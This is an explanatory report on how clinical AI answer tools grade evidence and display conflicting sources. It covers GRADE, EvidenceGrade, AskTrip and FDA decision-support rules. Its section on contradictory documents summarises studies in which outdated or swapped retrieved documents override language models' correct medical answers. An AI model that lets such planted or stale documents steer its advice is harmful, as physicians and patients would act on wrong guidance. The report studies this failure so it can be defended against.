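| Problem | What raters ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the studies have distorted the results? | A third of the women dropped out |
| Imprecision | Is the estimate too vague, usually because few people took part? | Only 40 women completed the trial |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree without a clear reason? | One trial favours three days, another seven |
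| Indirectness | Do the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question? | The trial enrolled only women under 50 |
| Publication bias | Have unfavourable studies probably gone unpublished? | All the trials are small and industry-funded |

Raters can also raise the certainty of rigorous observational studies, for example when the effect is very large. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception for harms that occur almost only in treated people. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. It had no comparison group, which would normally mean very low certainty. But these complications rarely happen to people who have not had the procedure, so the estimates are as trustworthy as those from a good trial. Software that graded evidence by study design alone would wrongly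 rate them as very low certainty.

GRADE also depends on judgement. In three reviews that Guyatt and colleagues describe, one team considered a study at high risk of bias if it failed one checklist item, another if it failed two and the third if it failed three. Careful raters can therefore disagree, which matters when researchers compare software's ratings with theirs.

### From a trial to a recommendation

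Suppose the invented bladder-infection trial assigned 30 women to three days of antibiotics and 30 to seven. Ten dropped out of each group, and 18 of the remaining 20 in each group were cured. The evidence starts with a rating of high because the trial was randomised. Raters lower it to moderate because the women who dropped out may have fared differently from those who stayed. They lower it again, to low, because the trial was small. The cure rates were equal, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 19 percentage points in favour of three days to 19 in favour of seven. If the trial enrolled only women under 50, the evidence would be rated very low for a 78-year-old.

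GRADE has standard wording for each level of certainty, as *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* illustrates. When certainty is high, a treatment "reduces" a risk. When it is moderate, the treatment "probably" does, and when it is low, it "may". When certainty is very low, the effects are "very uncertain". Because the evidence from this trial is rated low, a summary should say that three days may cure as many women as seven. If a model rewrites this as "Three days are enough", the text no longer shows the low rating.

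The panel then weighs the benefits against side effects, burden and cost, and considers what patients value. A strong recommendation means all or almost all fully informed patients would choose the treatment. A weak one, also called conditional, means most would but a minority would not. Here the panel would probably make a weak recommendation in favour of three days. The physician should then discuss the choice with the patient, who may fear a relapse more than side effects.

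A single grade for a treatment can hide differences in the certainty of evidence between its outcomes. Lima and colleagues reproduce a World Health Organization (WHO) table on baricitinib, a drug for severe or critical COVID-19. Four randomised trials with 10,815 patients found that it reduced the odds of death by 17%. This equals 110 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 130, a reduction of 20 with a confidence interval from 8 to 30. The certainty was high for death but only moderate for the need for mechanical ventilation, because that estimate was imprecise.

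A panel can also make a strong recommendation despite low certainty, for example when the disease is life-threatening. Outside such exceptions, Lima and colleagues regard this combination as a warning sign that a guideline is untrustworthy. A Brazilian anaesthesia guideline, *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, notes that a recommendation can also be weak even when the evidence is good. A clinician therefore can't infer the strength of a recommendation from the certainty of the evidence, or the certainty from the strength.

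### OpenEvidence's letter grades

OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which gives answers a letter grade for the evidence behind them, on 10 July 2026. In its press release, OpenEvidence (2026) argues that formal graded reviews exist for only a fraction of the questions clinicians ask. The company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, explained the method in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*:

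1. The system decides whether the question is suitable for grading.
2. It scores all the papers it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance.
3. A model weighs the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question.
4. The system assigns a letter from A to D, or U if it can't assign a grade.

| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
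| A | The best designs the question allows: randomised trials, careful systematic reviews, sound studies that follow patients forward in time (cohorts or registries), or up-to-date guidelines that make a strong recommendation |
| B | Moderate: suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples, indirect measures of benefit, or observational studies of a treatment |
| C | Limited: narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
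| D | Minimal: case reports, case series, laboratory or animal research, or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade assigned |

These letters do not correspond to GRADE's four levels. Observational studies of a treatment can get a B, which OpenEvidence describes as moderate, whereas GRADE starts them at low. GRADE also rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Grade A mixes the two, because a guideline's strong recommendation can count as top evidence. The WHO, for example, strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian flu on evidence of low or very low certainty. A similar recommendation in a current guideline would seem to qualify for an A under the published definition, although the model might lower the grade for other reasons.

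GRADE also requires a systematic search, while EvidenceGrade scores only the papers that OpenEvidence has retrieved. The librarians' test showed that the platform's references for one question can change within a month, so a grade could change without any new research.

iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE* lists further compromises. The search may miss negative studies, which are sometimes harder to find. The system may count several papers on the same patients as independent confirmation, or count a trial twice because a cited meta-analysis already includes it. An answer may also combine claims about diagnosis, treatment and safety that would each need a separate GRADE assessment. iatroX sells a competing tool. It attributes these points to OpenEvidence's own account but quotes little of it, so it is unclear how many of them the company itself has acknowledged. OpenEvidence's press release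 does call the feature "a complement to traditional evidence synthesis" and a starting point.

### AskTrip's two scores

AskTrip, the question-answering tool of the medical search engine Trip Database, used to rate the strength of evidence mainly by the type of source. Trip Database's *Understanding the strength of evidence in our clinical Q&A system* (2025) sorted references into four categories, with guidelines from major health bodies in the top one.

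The newer AskTrip Answer Score rates the evidence and the answer separately, each from 1 to 3. Evidence Strength depends on study type, consistency and directness, and is lower when the trials, reviews or guidelines have methodological problems. Answer Quality depends on whether the answer addresses the question, reports the evidence faithfully and draws suitably cautious conclusions.

In an example from Trip Database, a user asked whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. The closest article concerned a different concentration for an unrelated condition, so the evidence scored 1. But the answer scored 3 for quality because it correctly explained that salicylic acid softens and loosens skin, and stated that no study had compared the two products directly. A single score would have misrepresented either the quality of the answer or the strength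 of its evidence.

Clinicians were using Trip's score by 1 September 2026. The released version also showed a coloured overall rating, which two users misread. Trip Database (2026) reports that a clinician asked AskTrip about radiotherapy for osteoarthritis. AskTrip answered that the evidence was limited and the treatment still investigational, but a green box beside the answer read "Good". The clinician and a medical student thought this meant AskTrip's answer was more favourable to radiotherapy than another tool's. It took them some time to realise that the green box referred to confidence in the cautious answer.

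Trip removed the coloured overall rating within days. Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026) describes the new display, which shows "Evidence base" and "Answer quality" separately in neutral colours. This should reduce the confusion, but Trip has not reported testing whether it does.

Even a well-separated evidence score can be ambiguous. Trip Database's blog points out that "limited evidence" can mean that little research exists, that the database has a gap, or that the search failed to find suitable material. Searching elsewhere is worthwhile for a physician if the tool's search failed, but achieves little if nobody has done the research. "We found no trial of three days of treatment in women over 75" would be more useful than "limited evidence", especially if the tool also listed where it had searched.

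Some questions don't suit an evidence score. The same blog describes a user who asked how sexual rights differ from reproductive rights. The user wanted a definition, but AskTrip criticised its sources for lacking "exhaustive empirical validation". EvidenceGrade first checks whether a question is suitable, which may prevent some such mistakes.

### Could clinicians take the grade for a verdict on the answer?

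An A for the evidence does not mean the answer is probably right, because the model may have misread the studies. Suppose conclusions based on high-certainty evidence hold up 95% of the time, and a tool reports them correctly 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, only about 86% of its answers state a conclusion that holds up. For example, the trials of a heart drug may earn an A even though the tool's answer gives a dangerously high dose.

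In its press release, OpenEvidence says the feature grades evidence in terms of "the safety with which physicians can apply that evidence". A busy physician could easily misread this to mean that an answer marked A is safe to follow.

The AskTrip case is the closest real example, but it involved a different mistake. The clinician and student read a rating of the answer as support for the treatment, whereas the worry about EvidenceGrade is that clinicians will read a rating of the evidence as a rating of the answer. One incident can't show how common either mistake is, but it does show that a clinician can misread a rating even when the text beside it is clear.

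An experiment could measure the risk by showing clinicians right and wrong answers, all citing strong studies, and showing the grade to only half of the clinicians. If those who saw an A accepted more of the wrong answers, the objection would be correct. Low grades need testing too, because a clinician might dismiss an accurate answer such as "nobody knows whether this works" when it comes with a D.

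AskTrip's separate score for the answer would help only if it detected misreadings. Among the first 20,000 questions, 49.7% had a quality label of "High" or "Good". But Trip Database cautions on its blog that the data it analysed did not include the answers, references or scoring rules, so nobody could use the data to check what the labels mean.

### Do automated ratings match those of trained people?

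No published study appears to have compared EvidenceGrade with trained GRADE raters. iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* proposes having GRADE-trained reviewers assess the same questions without relying on the tool.

Studies of narrower tasks give some idea of what to expect. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* compared an older model with human reviewers on risk of bias, the first of GRADE's five problems. The model and the reviewers agreed more often than chance would explain. On overall risk of bias, they agreed more often than some pairs of human reviewers in earlier research, but clearly less often than the most consistent pairs, who agreed about 80% of the time. The model did better at judging whether a trial had randomised its patients properly, where it agreed with reviewers about as often as reviewers agree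 with each other.

Models seem to do best with simple checklists. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* compared ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with human ratings of 91 articles. The average disagreement, measured by entropy, was 0.167 for PEDro, a simple checklist, and 0.570 for RoB 2, a tool for trials that requires several steps of judgement. Guyatt and colleagues note that human raters also often disagree when they use RoB 2, so some of the gap may come from the tool itself.

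Newer models were uneven as well. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,423 articles. Agreement with human raters ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement), depending on the aspect of quality. The articles were about medical education, so the figures may differ for treatment trials.

When language models grade evidence, leniency may be a bigger problem than random disagreement. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review, describes two studies in which language models rated how well organisations had developed their guidelines. In one, the model's scores for 28 guidelines were on average 12.5% higher than those of human appraisers. In the other, which covered 54 documents, the gap was between 22 and 60 percentage points, depending on the aspect of development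 being rated. Models tended to give credit for steps that the guidelines had not described. Similar leniency in grading evidence would produce too many high grades, although neither study tested GRADE ratings.

A developer could start by comparing its system's grades with existing ratings. OpenEvidence, for example, has a partnership with Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews and rates the certainty of evidence using GRADE. OpenEvidence could hide the Cochrane reviews from its system, have the system grade the same questions from the remaining literature, and publish how often the grades differ and in which direction. Giving an A to evidence that Cochrane rated as low certainty would be a more serious error than giving a low grade to evidence that Cochrane rated as high certainty.

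### What clinicians do with ratings and recommendations

Guideline organisations adopted evidence ratings before much research existed on how readers use them. In 2006, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* found no published study that compared graded with ungraded recommendations. Three small unpublished studies suggested that users preferred the graded versions.

Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues later ran a randomised trial with 496 clinicians in ten countries, *Do clinicians want recommendations?* (2018). Each clinician read two cases, each with a summary of evidence of low or very low certainty. One case also included the guideline panel's recommendation. The clinicians answered four questions on each summary, about the risk without treatment, the size of the effect, its confidence interval and the certainty of the evidence. The table shows how many got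 all four right and, for the strong recommendations, how many would have done what the panel advised.

| Case | Panel's recommendation | All four right, with recommendation | All four right, without | Would do as advised, with recommendation | Would do as advised, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oseltamivir for avian flu | Strong, for | 39% | 39% | 79% | 54% |
| Aspirin for people with a clotting tendency but no symptoms | Strong, against | 25% | 32% | 91% | 85% |
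| Higher potassium intake | Weak | 40% | 43% | – | – |
| Compression stockings on long journeys | Weak | 44% | 57% | – | – |

Most clinicians misunderstood at least part of the evidence in every case except the one on stockings. In that case, 57% of those who were not shown a recommendation got everything right. Adding the recommendation did not improve understanding, and it significantly reduced understanding in the stockings case (p = 0.02). This may be because clinicians who already knew the panel's advice read the summary less carefully.

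The recommendation raised the share of clinicians who intended to give oseltamivir by 25 percentage points. Without it, 84% thought the drug's benefits outweighed its harms, but only 54% would have recommended the drug to the patient. The effect for aspirin was small, and the six-percentage-point gap in the table could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.01 applies to answers on a four-point scale from "yes" to "no", not to that gap.

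In one study, more than 80% of clinicians said they preferred to have a recommendation, whether it was strong or weak. Most of them worked at teaching hospitals, and they were deciding on written cases. Several of the researchers belong to the group that develops GRADE.

The trial tested the effect of adding a recommendation. Both versions of each case included a certainty rating, so the trial can't show whether clinicians act more cautiously when they see "low certainty". It also involved no AI answers. Layout may matter too, since Neumann and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which better tables of findings improved understanding.

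If clinicians respond to AI answers in the same way, many will misunderstand a letter grade or certainty label shown without explanation. They will probably respond more to the advice than to the grade or label, so they need to know who is giving the advice. In the bladder-infection case, a tool could write "The guideline panel weakly recommends three days, based on one small trial (low certainty)." If no panel has made a recommendation, it could write "No guideline recommendation found; this suggestion is the AI's own." A physician could then tell whether the advice came from experts who had weighed benefits and harms or from a model that had summarised papers.

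## How should conflicting sources be shown?

A tool will sometimes find that two guideline panels give different advice. Some of these conflicts disappear once the tool checks which document is current and which patients each one covers. Others remain because experts drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Clinicians need to see these remaining conflicts and the reasons for them. Language models often can't distinguish the two kinds, and there is little research on what clinicians do when a tool reports a disagreement.

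### Which conflicts are real disagreements?

The examples in the table are invented.

| Conflict | Example | Can the tool resolve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two current guidelines | One panel advises three days of antibiotics for women over 65, another seven | Often not, if the panels weighed the same evidence differently |
| An outdated source and a new one | The old edition of a guideline advises seven days, the new edition three | Yes, by date, if the new edition replaces the old |
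| Trials with opposite results | One trial favours three days, another seven | Sometimes, by population, dose or quality |
| Drug references that rate an interaction differently | One calls it "major", the other "moderate" | Often, by comparing what each advises the physician to do |
| A retrieved source and the model's training | The document advises seven days, but the model would have answered three | Only by finding out which is current and sound |

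Two drug references may rate the same interaction differently, one as "major" and the other as "moderate", and still give the same instruction, such as checking the patient's potassium after a week. A warning about that difference would waste the physician's time. But the physician needs to know if one reference advises against combining the drugs and the other allows it with monitoring.

Real disagreements may be a small share of the conflicts that software detects. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, collected 88,617 questions for which a database of research findings listed both a positive and a negative result. An AI agent read two to four abstracts for each question and classed 37% of the sets as compatible. Another 51% were "apparent" conflicts, which differences between the studies could explain, and 10% were "substantive" conflicts, which the abstracts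 did not resolve. The other 3% did not answer the question. Many of the questions were about genes and cells, so the shares may differ for treatment advice.

Guidelines seem to disagree more often. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) cites an analysis of guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease. The recommendations fell into 124 groups by topic, and only 44 groups (35%) were consistent.

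Some guidelines conflict only for patients who have two conditions at once. Xie and Du compared recommendations from 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. They found 37 pairs that gave opposite advice for the same patients, 115 in which advice for a subgroup contradicted the general advice, and 2,442 that clashed only where two groups of patients overlapped. For example, one guideline may recommend the drug to protect the kidneys while another warns against it in people with low blood pressure. Neither is wrong, but a patient with kidney disease and low blood pressure gets contradictory advice. A tool can spot this conflict only if the physician has mentioned both conditions.

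### One trial, two verdicts

ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) is a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms much worse. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes how official bodies differ on treating it with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, rules out CBT and graded exercise as primary treatments in its current guideline, NG206, reversing its earlier guideline, CG53. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical treatments, reports a short-term benefit from CBT. Both bodies considered the British PACE trial but appraised it differently.

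Suppose a physician asks whether to offer CBT to a patient with ME/CFS. The three displays below use invented wording for the positions that Chen reports. A tool could blend the sources into one answer:

> CBT may bring some short-term benefit in ME/CFS but should not be the primary treatment. [NICE; IQWiG]

It could give one answer with a notice of disagreement:

> CBT should not be the primary treatment for ME/CFS. [NICE]
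> Sources differ: a German assessment found a short-term benefit. [IQWiG]

Or it could set the positions side by side:

| | NICE (England) | IQWiG (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Position on CBT | Not as a primary treatment | Short-term benefit |
| Type of document | Guideline | Assessment of the evidence |
| Trial in dispute | PACE | PACE |

> Why they differ: the two bodies judged the results of the same trial differently.

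The blended answer hides the dispute over how far to trust PACE, though it is not false, since a treatment can bring a short-term benefit and still be a poor choice as the primary treatment. A physician might also take the two citations as independent sets of evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar mistake in language models, which overweight several papers from the same trial as if each were separate support.

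From the short notice, the physician learns that someone disagrees but not why, and can't tell whether the German assessment is older, concerns different patients or rests on better data. Only the side-by-side version includes this information, but it takes the longest to read. Adding an eight-word reason to the notice ("after a different appraisal of the same trial") would provide most of the same information.

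If the search also returns NICE's earlier guideline, the tool should not present it as a third position, because NICE has replaced it. A line such as "NICE no longer recommends this" could still help a physician who remembers the old advice. Publication dates can't settle the difference between NICE and IQWiG, because neither body has authority to replace the other's conclusions.

### How software finds a conflict

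Software usually looks for contradictions by comparing statements in pairs. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, did this with research abstracts about medicines sold in Australia:

1. The software splits each abstract into sentences.
2. It keeps pairs of sentences from different abstracts that are similar enough in meaning to be about the same thing.
3. A classifier estimates the probability that the sentences in each pair contradict each other.
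4. The highest probability for any pair becomes the score for the two abstracts.

Twenty ten-sentence abstracts contain 19,000 such pairs, so the filter in step 2 saves a lot of computation. But one misjudged pair, such as a sentence about children and another about adults, is enough to give two abstracts a high score. By the paper's counts, 29% of the documents had an average contradiction score of at least 0.8 out of 1 against the others retrieved for the same question. That seems too high to reflect real disagreement, and many of these are probably false alarms.

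Xie and Du's system turns each recommendation into a logical rule with a condition and an action. A program called a solver then checks whether any patient could meet the conditions of two rules that prescribe opposite actions. The system's F1 score for detecting conflicts was 0.861, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5. F1 combines the share of real conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that are real, and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 and the other general models missed more than 80% of the conflicts. The comparison somewhat favours the new system because Xie and Du built the test from its output, which clinical experts then corrected. Conflicts that the system never found could not count against it. The system also translated only 80.1% of the recommendations correctly. Its most common error was losing context, such as a section heading that limited the advice to people with diabetes.

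A newer document does not necessarily replace an older one. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses a sensible rule to build its test questions, linking two guidelines as versions of the same advice only if the same organisation issued both on the same topic and the later one cites the earlier. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) describes a system that also looks for wording that signals a replacement. If the order of two conflicting facts is unclear, the system leaves them unordered and does not assume that the newer one is right.

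A tool can check for retractions by looking up each paper in PubMed, which marks retracted articles. This won't reveal that a guideline relied on a trial that was later retracted, so the tool would also have to check the guideline's references.

People can also record known conflicts by hand. Chen's system for ME/CFS has a list of four topics on which official sources disagree. When a question matches one of these topics and the retrieved passages disagree, the system instructs the model to attribute each position to its source. On questions about guideline conflicts, the system earned 92.5% of the available points, compared with 86.2% for a version without this adjustment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 90.4% without the system, so the advantage over a strong general model was small. Chen also wrote the test, and a small language model graded most of the answers. Clinicians can easily inspect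 such a list, but someone has to update it for every disease the tool covers.

### What models do with contradictory documents

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 920 sets, each with a yes-or-no health question, one document supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six small open models on the same sets. The table shows the share of correct answers.

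| Documents supplied | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Six open models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Correct one only | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Wrong one only | 64.5% | 42.3% | 42.5% |
| Correct one first, then wrong | 94.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Wrong one first, then correct | 81.1% | 78.8% | 71.4% |

GPT-4o scored 13 percentage points lower when the wrong document came first. Reversing the order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the open models' answers, depending on the model. A physician can't know the order in which a tool gave the model its sources. A developer could run each question twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat a changed answer as a sign of conflict, although this wouldn't show which answer was right.

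The documents were ordinary web pages, some of very poor quality, and the models are no longer current. The scores also look better than they are because the right answer was "no" in 73.5% of the sets. A program that always answered "no" would have come close to the score GPT-4o got without documents.

The models' confidence did not reliably reflect the conflict between sources. When Han, Lan and Kilicoglu gave the open models only the wrong document, the average calibration error was 0.456, eight times as high as with only the correct one. Adding a correct document before the wrong one made four of the six models more certain, even though their sources now disagreed. The researchers also trained a detector to identify answers that were confidently wrong. When the models answered only about half of the questions, using the detector to help choose which ones raised accuracy by an average of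 20 points with the wrong document alone and 10 points with the wrong document first. But they trained a separate detector for each arrangement of documents, and in real use the arrangement is unknown. A detector trained on other arrangements did worse than the model's confidence alone.

Outdated documents can be even more persuasive. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 87 cases in which official medical advice had changed. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gave the current advice in 83 of them without any documents. After it was given a single outdated document, 74 of those 83 answers were no longer correct. In two small open models, an outdated document overturned 30% and 37% of correct answers when the prompt was neutral, and 66% and 75% when the prompt added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.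 Developers of source-linked tools often give similar instructions to stop models from answering from memory.

Showing the models dates did little to solve the problem. In another test, the researchers kept an old document the same and changed only the date of the question. Two large open models should have switched from the old advice to the new in all 50 cases, but one switched in six and the other in seven. When the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50 cases. Guideline organisations could therefore help by publishing machine-readable records of which document each new one replaces and from what date.

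Models also tend to accept a retrieved source that contradicts common knowledge. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi et al., 2026) took questions about real trials and replaced the name of the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine models tested mostly answered as if the trials were genuine, even when the treatment was heroin. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little, and no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average. Answering this way was partly reasonable because the questions asked what the supplied studies showed, but the models rarely added a warning. A tool could answer once without the documents and once with them, and alert the physician when the two answers differ.

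Contradictions between sources do not always harm answers as much as reported. Javadi and colleagues gave five models the abstracts that contradicted each other most, and report that the answers' word overlap with official medicine leaflets fell by 18.2% on average, but the scores in the paper imply a fall of about 13%. Overlap also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the loss probably came from using less relevant abstracts. Word overlap is a weak measure of whether an answer is correct.

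### How physicians react to contradictory evidence

Physicians may not notice a conflict unless someone points it out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians could have learned this from experience, because they saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

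| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Treated, "high sensitivity" | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating (0–100) | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and rated it as more effective for them. In the second, the drug did nothing, but the physicians still rated its effectiveness well above zero for both groups. Physicians who thought the AI was more reliable were no more influenced by its labels than other physicians.

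This may be partly because the physicians saw little evidence that would have corrected them. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable, because the disease was invented and the physicians had no other information about it. The contradiction emerged gradually over many patients, whereas conflicting guidelines contradict each other explicitly. The results therefore suggest a tool should state a conflict outright, but they don't show how physicians would react if it did.

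*Physicians' information-seeking, appraising, and clinical decision-making practices for drug prescriptions* (Nath, Meyer and Templier, 2025) gives some idea of how physicians settle doubts in practice, based on interviews with 11 physicians in Canada and Bangladesh. With a patient in the room, the physicians used whatever they could reach quickly, such as a medical website or a pharmacist. Few appraised new studies themselves, and most relied on sources that experts had already assessed and on the opinions of specialists and senior colleagues. One ophthalmologist described a dinner at which a retina specialist said a drug's side effects outweighed its benefits. The colleagues at the table all said they had not tried it, and the ophthalmologist decided to keep the drug as a last resort.

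The interviews were about new drugs, not conflicting guidelines, and 11 people can't represent the profession. Still, if two guidelines disagreed, physicians with these habits would probably ask a colleague before reading both. A display could make that conversation easier by stating the disagreement in one sentence.

### Show every disagreement or resolve it first?

One argument for resolving conflicts first is that it saves clinicians time. If treatment questions resembled those collected by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, a tool that reported every pair of opposite findings would raise nine unnecessary warnings for each real disagreement, and physicians would soon ignore them all. Showing two positions side by side can also create false balance, because equal columns suggest equal support. For example, one document pair in *HealthContradict* contains a page on the lung risks of vaping and a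 page that calls vaping harmless. Presenting these as rival positions would not make any physician better informed. Neumann and colleagues also found that most clinicians prefer to have a recommendation.

A tool that resolves a conflict makes a judgement that the physician can't see, and models often judge badly. The eight models tested by Zhang, Ma and colleagues recognised only about half of the substantive conflicts, and they classed 34.9% as differences that the study conditions could explain. Even when told that a conflict was real and how to handle it, the models reached the conclusion that expert reviewers chose in only 4% to 34% of cases.

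Those low scores partly reflect the researchers' own position that an answer should give one main conclusion and list the opposing findings as limitations. Answers that presented both sides without choosing counted as failures and made up 69% of the total. Requiring a choice was fair in this test because the reviewers had kept only conflicts in which one side was clearly better supported. It would be a poor rule where two guideline panels have considered the same trial and still disagree.

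Instructions that pressed models to choose made them commit to a conclusion more often, but more of their answers contradicted themselves or gave reasons that the abstracts did not support. The strongest model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, committed most often. In 42% of its failures, it chose a conclusion that one of the sources supported but the reviewers had not preferred. A physician who checked the citation would find a real study that supported the answer, and no sign that the stronger evidence favored a different conclusion.

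A model can also review the documents a second time to resolve a conflict before the user sees it. *ConflictScore* (2026), which tests general questions, includes a prompt that shows a model the evidence against its own claim and tells it to decide which sources are most reliable. This may improve the final answer, but the user sees only a letter, A or B.

Chen's system combines both approaches. It presents both positions when a question matches one of its listed topics. For other questions, it ranks passages marked as disputed lower so that the disagreement doesn't appear unless the physician asks about it. This keeps ordinary answers short, but a physician who doesn't know about a dispute may not phrase the question in a way that brings it up.

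A reasonable compromise is for the tool to resolve conflicts that depend on facts a physician can check, such as whether an organisation has replaced its guideline or whether a trial enrolled children. The tool should still name any source it set aside, as in "Not used: NICE CG53, replaced by NG206." If the conflict depends on how to appraise a trial or weigh a benefit against a harm, the tool should attribute each position and explain why they differ. It can avoid false balance by stating how much evidence supports each side. When the recommendations for a patient's two conditions conflict, it can name both and the risk each is meant to prevent.

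This compromise is inferred from how models fail, not from evidence that clinicians make better decisions with it. It is unclear whether any trial has tested a conflict indicator with clinicians. Vinas and colleagues did not test one, and the experiments with contradictory documents measured only the models' answers.

Such a trial would also need different measures from those used for confidence scores, because a real disagreement between guidelines has no known right answer. Researchers could ask physicians which bodies disagree and why, time how long they take, and check whether their choice changes with the patient's priorities. They would also need cases in which one source is out of date, to see whether a notice of disagreement makes physicians doubt advice that nobody disputes any more.

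## What do regulators and professional bodies require clinicians to be shown?

US rules give developers a strong reason to show clinicians the sources behind an answer. But neither those rules nor the European Union's AI Act requires a tool to show a confidence score or a notice of conflicting evidence with each answer. The US rules mostly concern whether a clinician could check the advice, and much of the information they cover describes the tool as a whole.

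### The US exemption for advice that clinicians can check

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted decision-support software that passes all four parts of a test:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or raw signals from laboratory instruments or from sensors such as heart monitors.
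2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's details, studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the test. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reproduces the text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth part of the test in other ways, but those who ignore it risk having FDA treat their product as a device.

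The tool in the invented bladder-infection case passes the first part if the physician only types a question, but would fail if it also read a kidney scan. For the second part, FDA expects information to match the quality of published studies and guidelines, to have been independently verified as accurate, and to omit nothing material. A language model that writes part of its answer from memory may not meet this standard. In one of FDA's examples, software that drafts a diagnostic recommendation for a radiology report remains a device if it uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. If FDA applied the same reasoning to written answers, a tool could lose its exemption because of a correct sentence with no traceable source.

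Software passes the third part of the test if it lists options rather than giving a specific directive. "Three days are enough" is a single recommendation, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the rest of the test. If one guideline panel advises three days and another seven, both options are arguably appropriate, so a tool that lists both is legally safer than one that picks, which gives developers some reason to show conflicting guidelines. FDA may apply the one-option condition loosely, though. One of its examples of acceptable software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, even though several drugs would work for many infections.

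### What FDA recommends showing

The table lists FDA's main recommendations for the fourth part of the test, with invented examples of how the bladder-infection tool might follow them.

| Subject | What FDA recommends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Name the intended users and patients | "For physicians treating adults. Not for emergencies." |
| Inputs | List the information the software needs and how good it must be | Age, kidney function, recent infections |
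| Method | Summarise the approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies | How the tool searches, and how often reviewers judged its answers correct |
| Sources | Identify them and make them available, for example with a guideline's date or version | "2025 edition", with a link |
| Patient | Show relevant details and anything missing or unexpected | "Kidney function not given" |

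Developers can put much of this in the labelling, which a busy physician may never open. The notice about missing information belongs in the answer itself. Validation results are the listed item closest to displayed confidence, but they describe the tool's average performance, not the chance that a particular answer is right.

Some of FDA's examples are more demanding. One program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. FDA doesn't consider it a device because it gives professionals the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and briefly summarises each study's strength, including the number of patients and whether the study was randomised. A similar program for depression treatments remains a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. By that standard, a tool might count as a device if it cites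 a trial that the physician can't read because of a paywall, although neither example mentions paywalls. A summary of each study's strength also provides less than a GRADE rating of the evidence as a whole.

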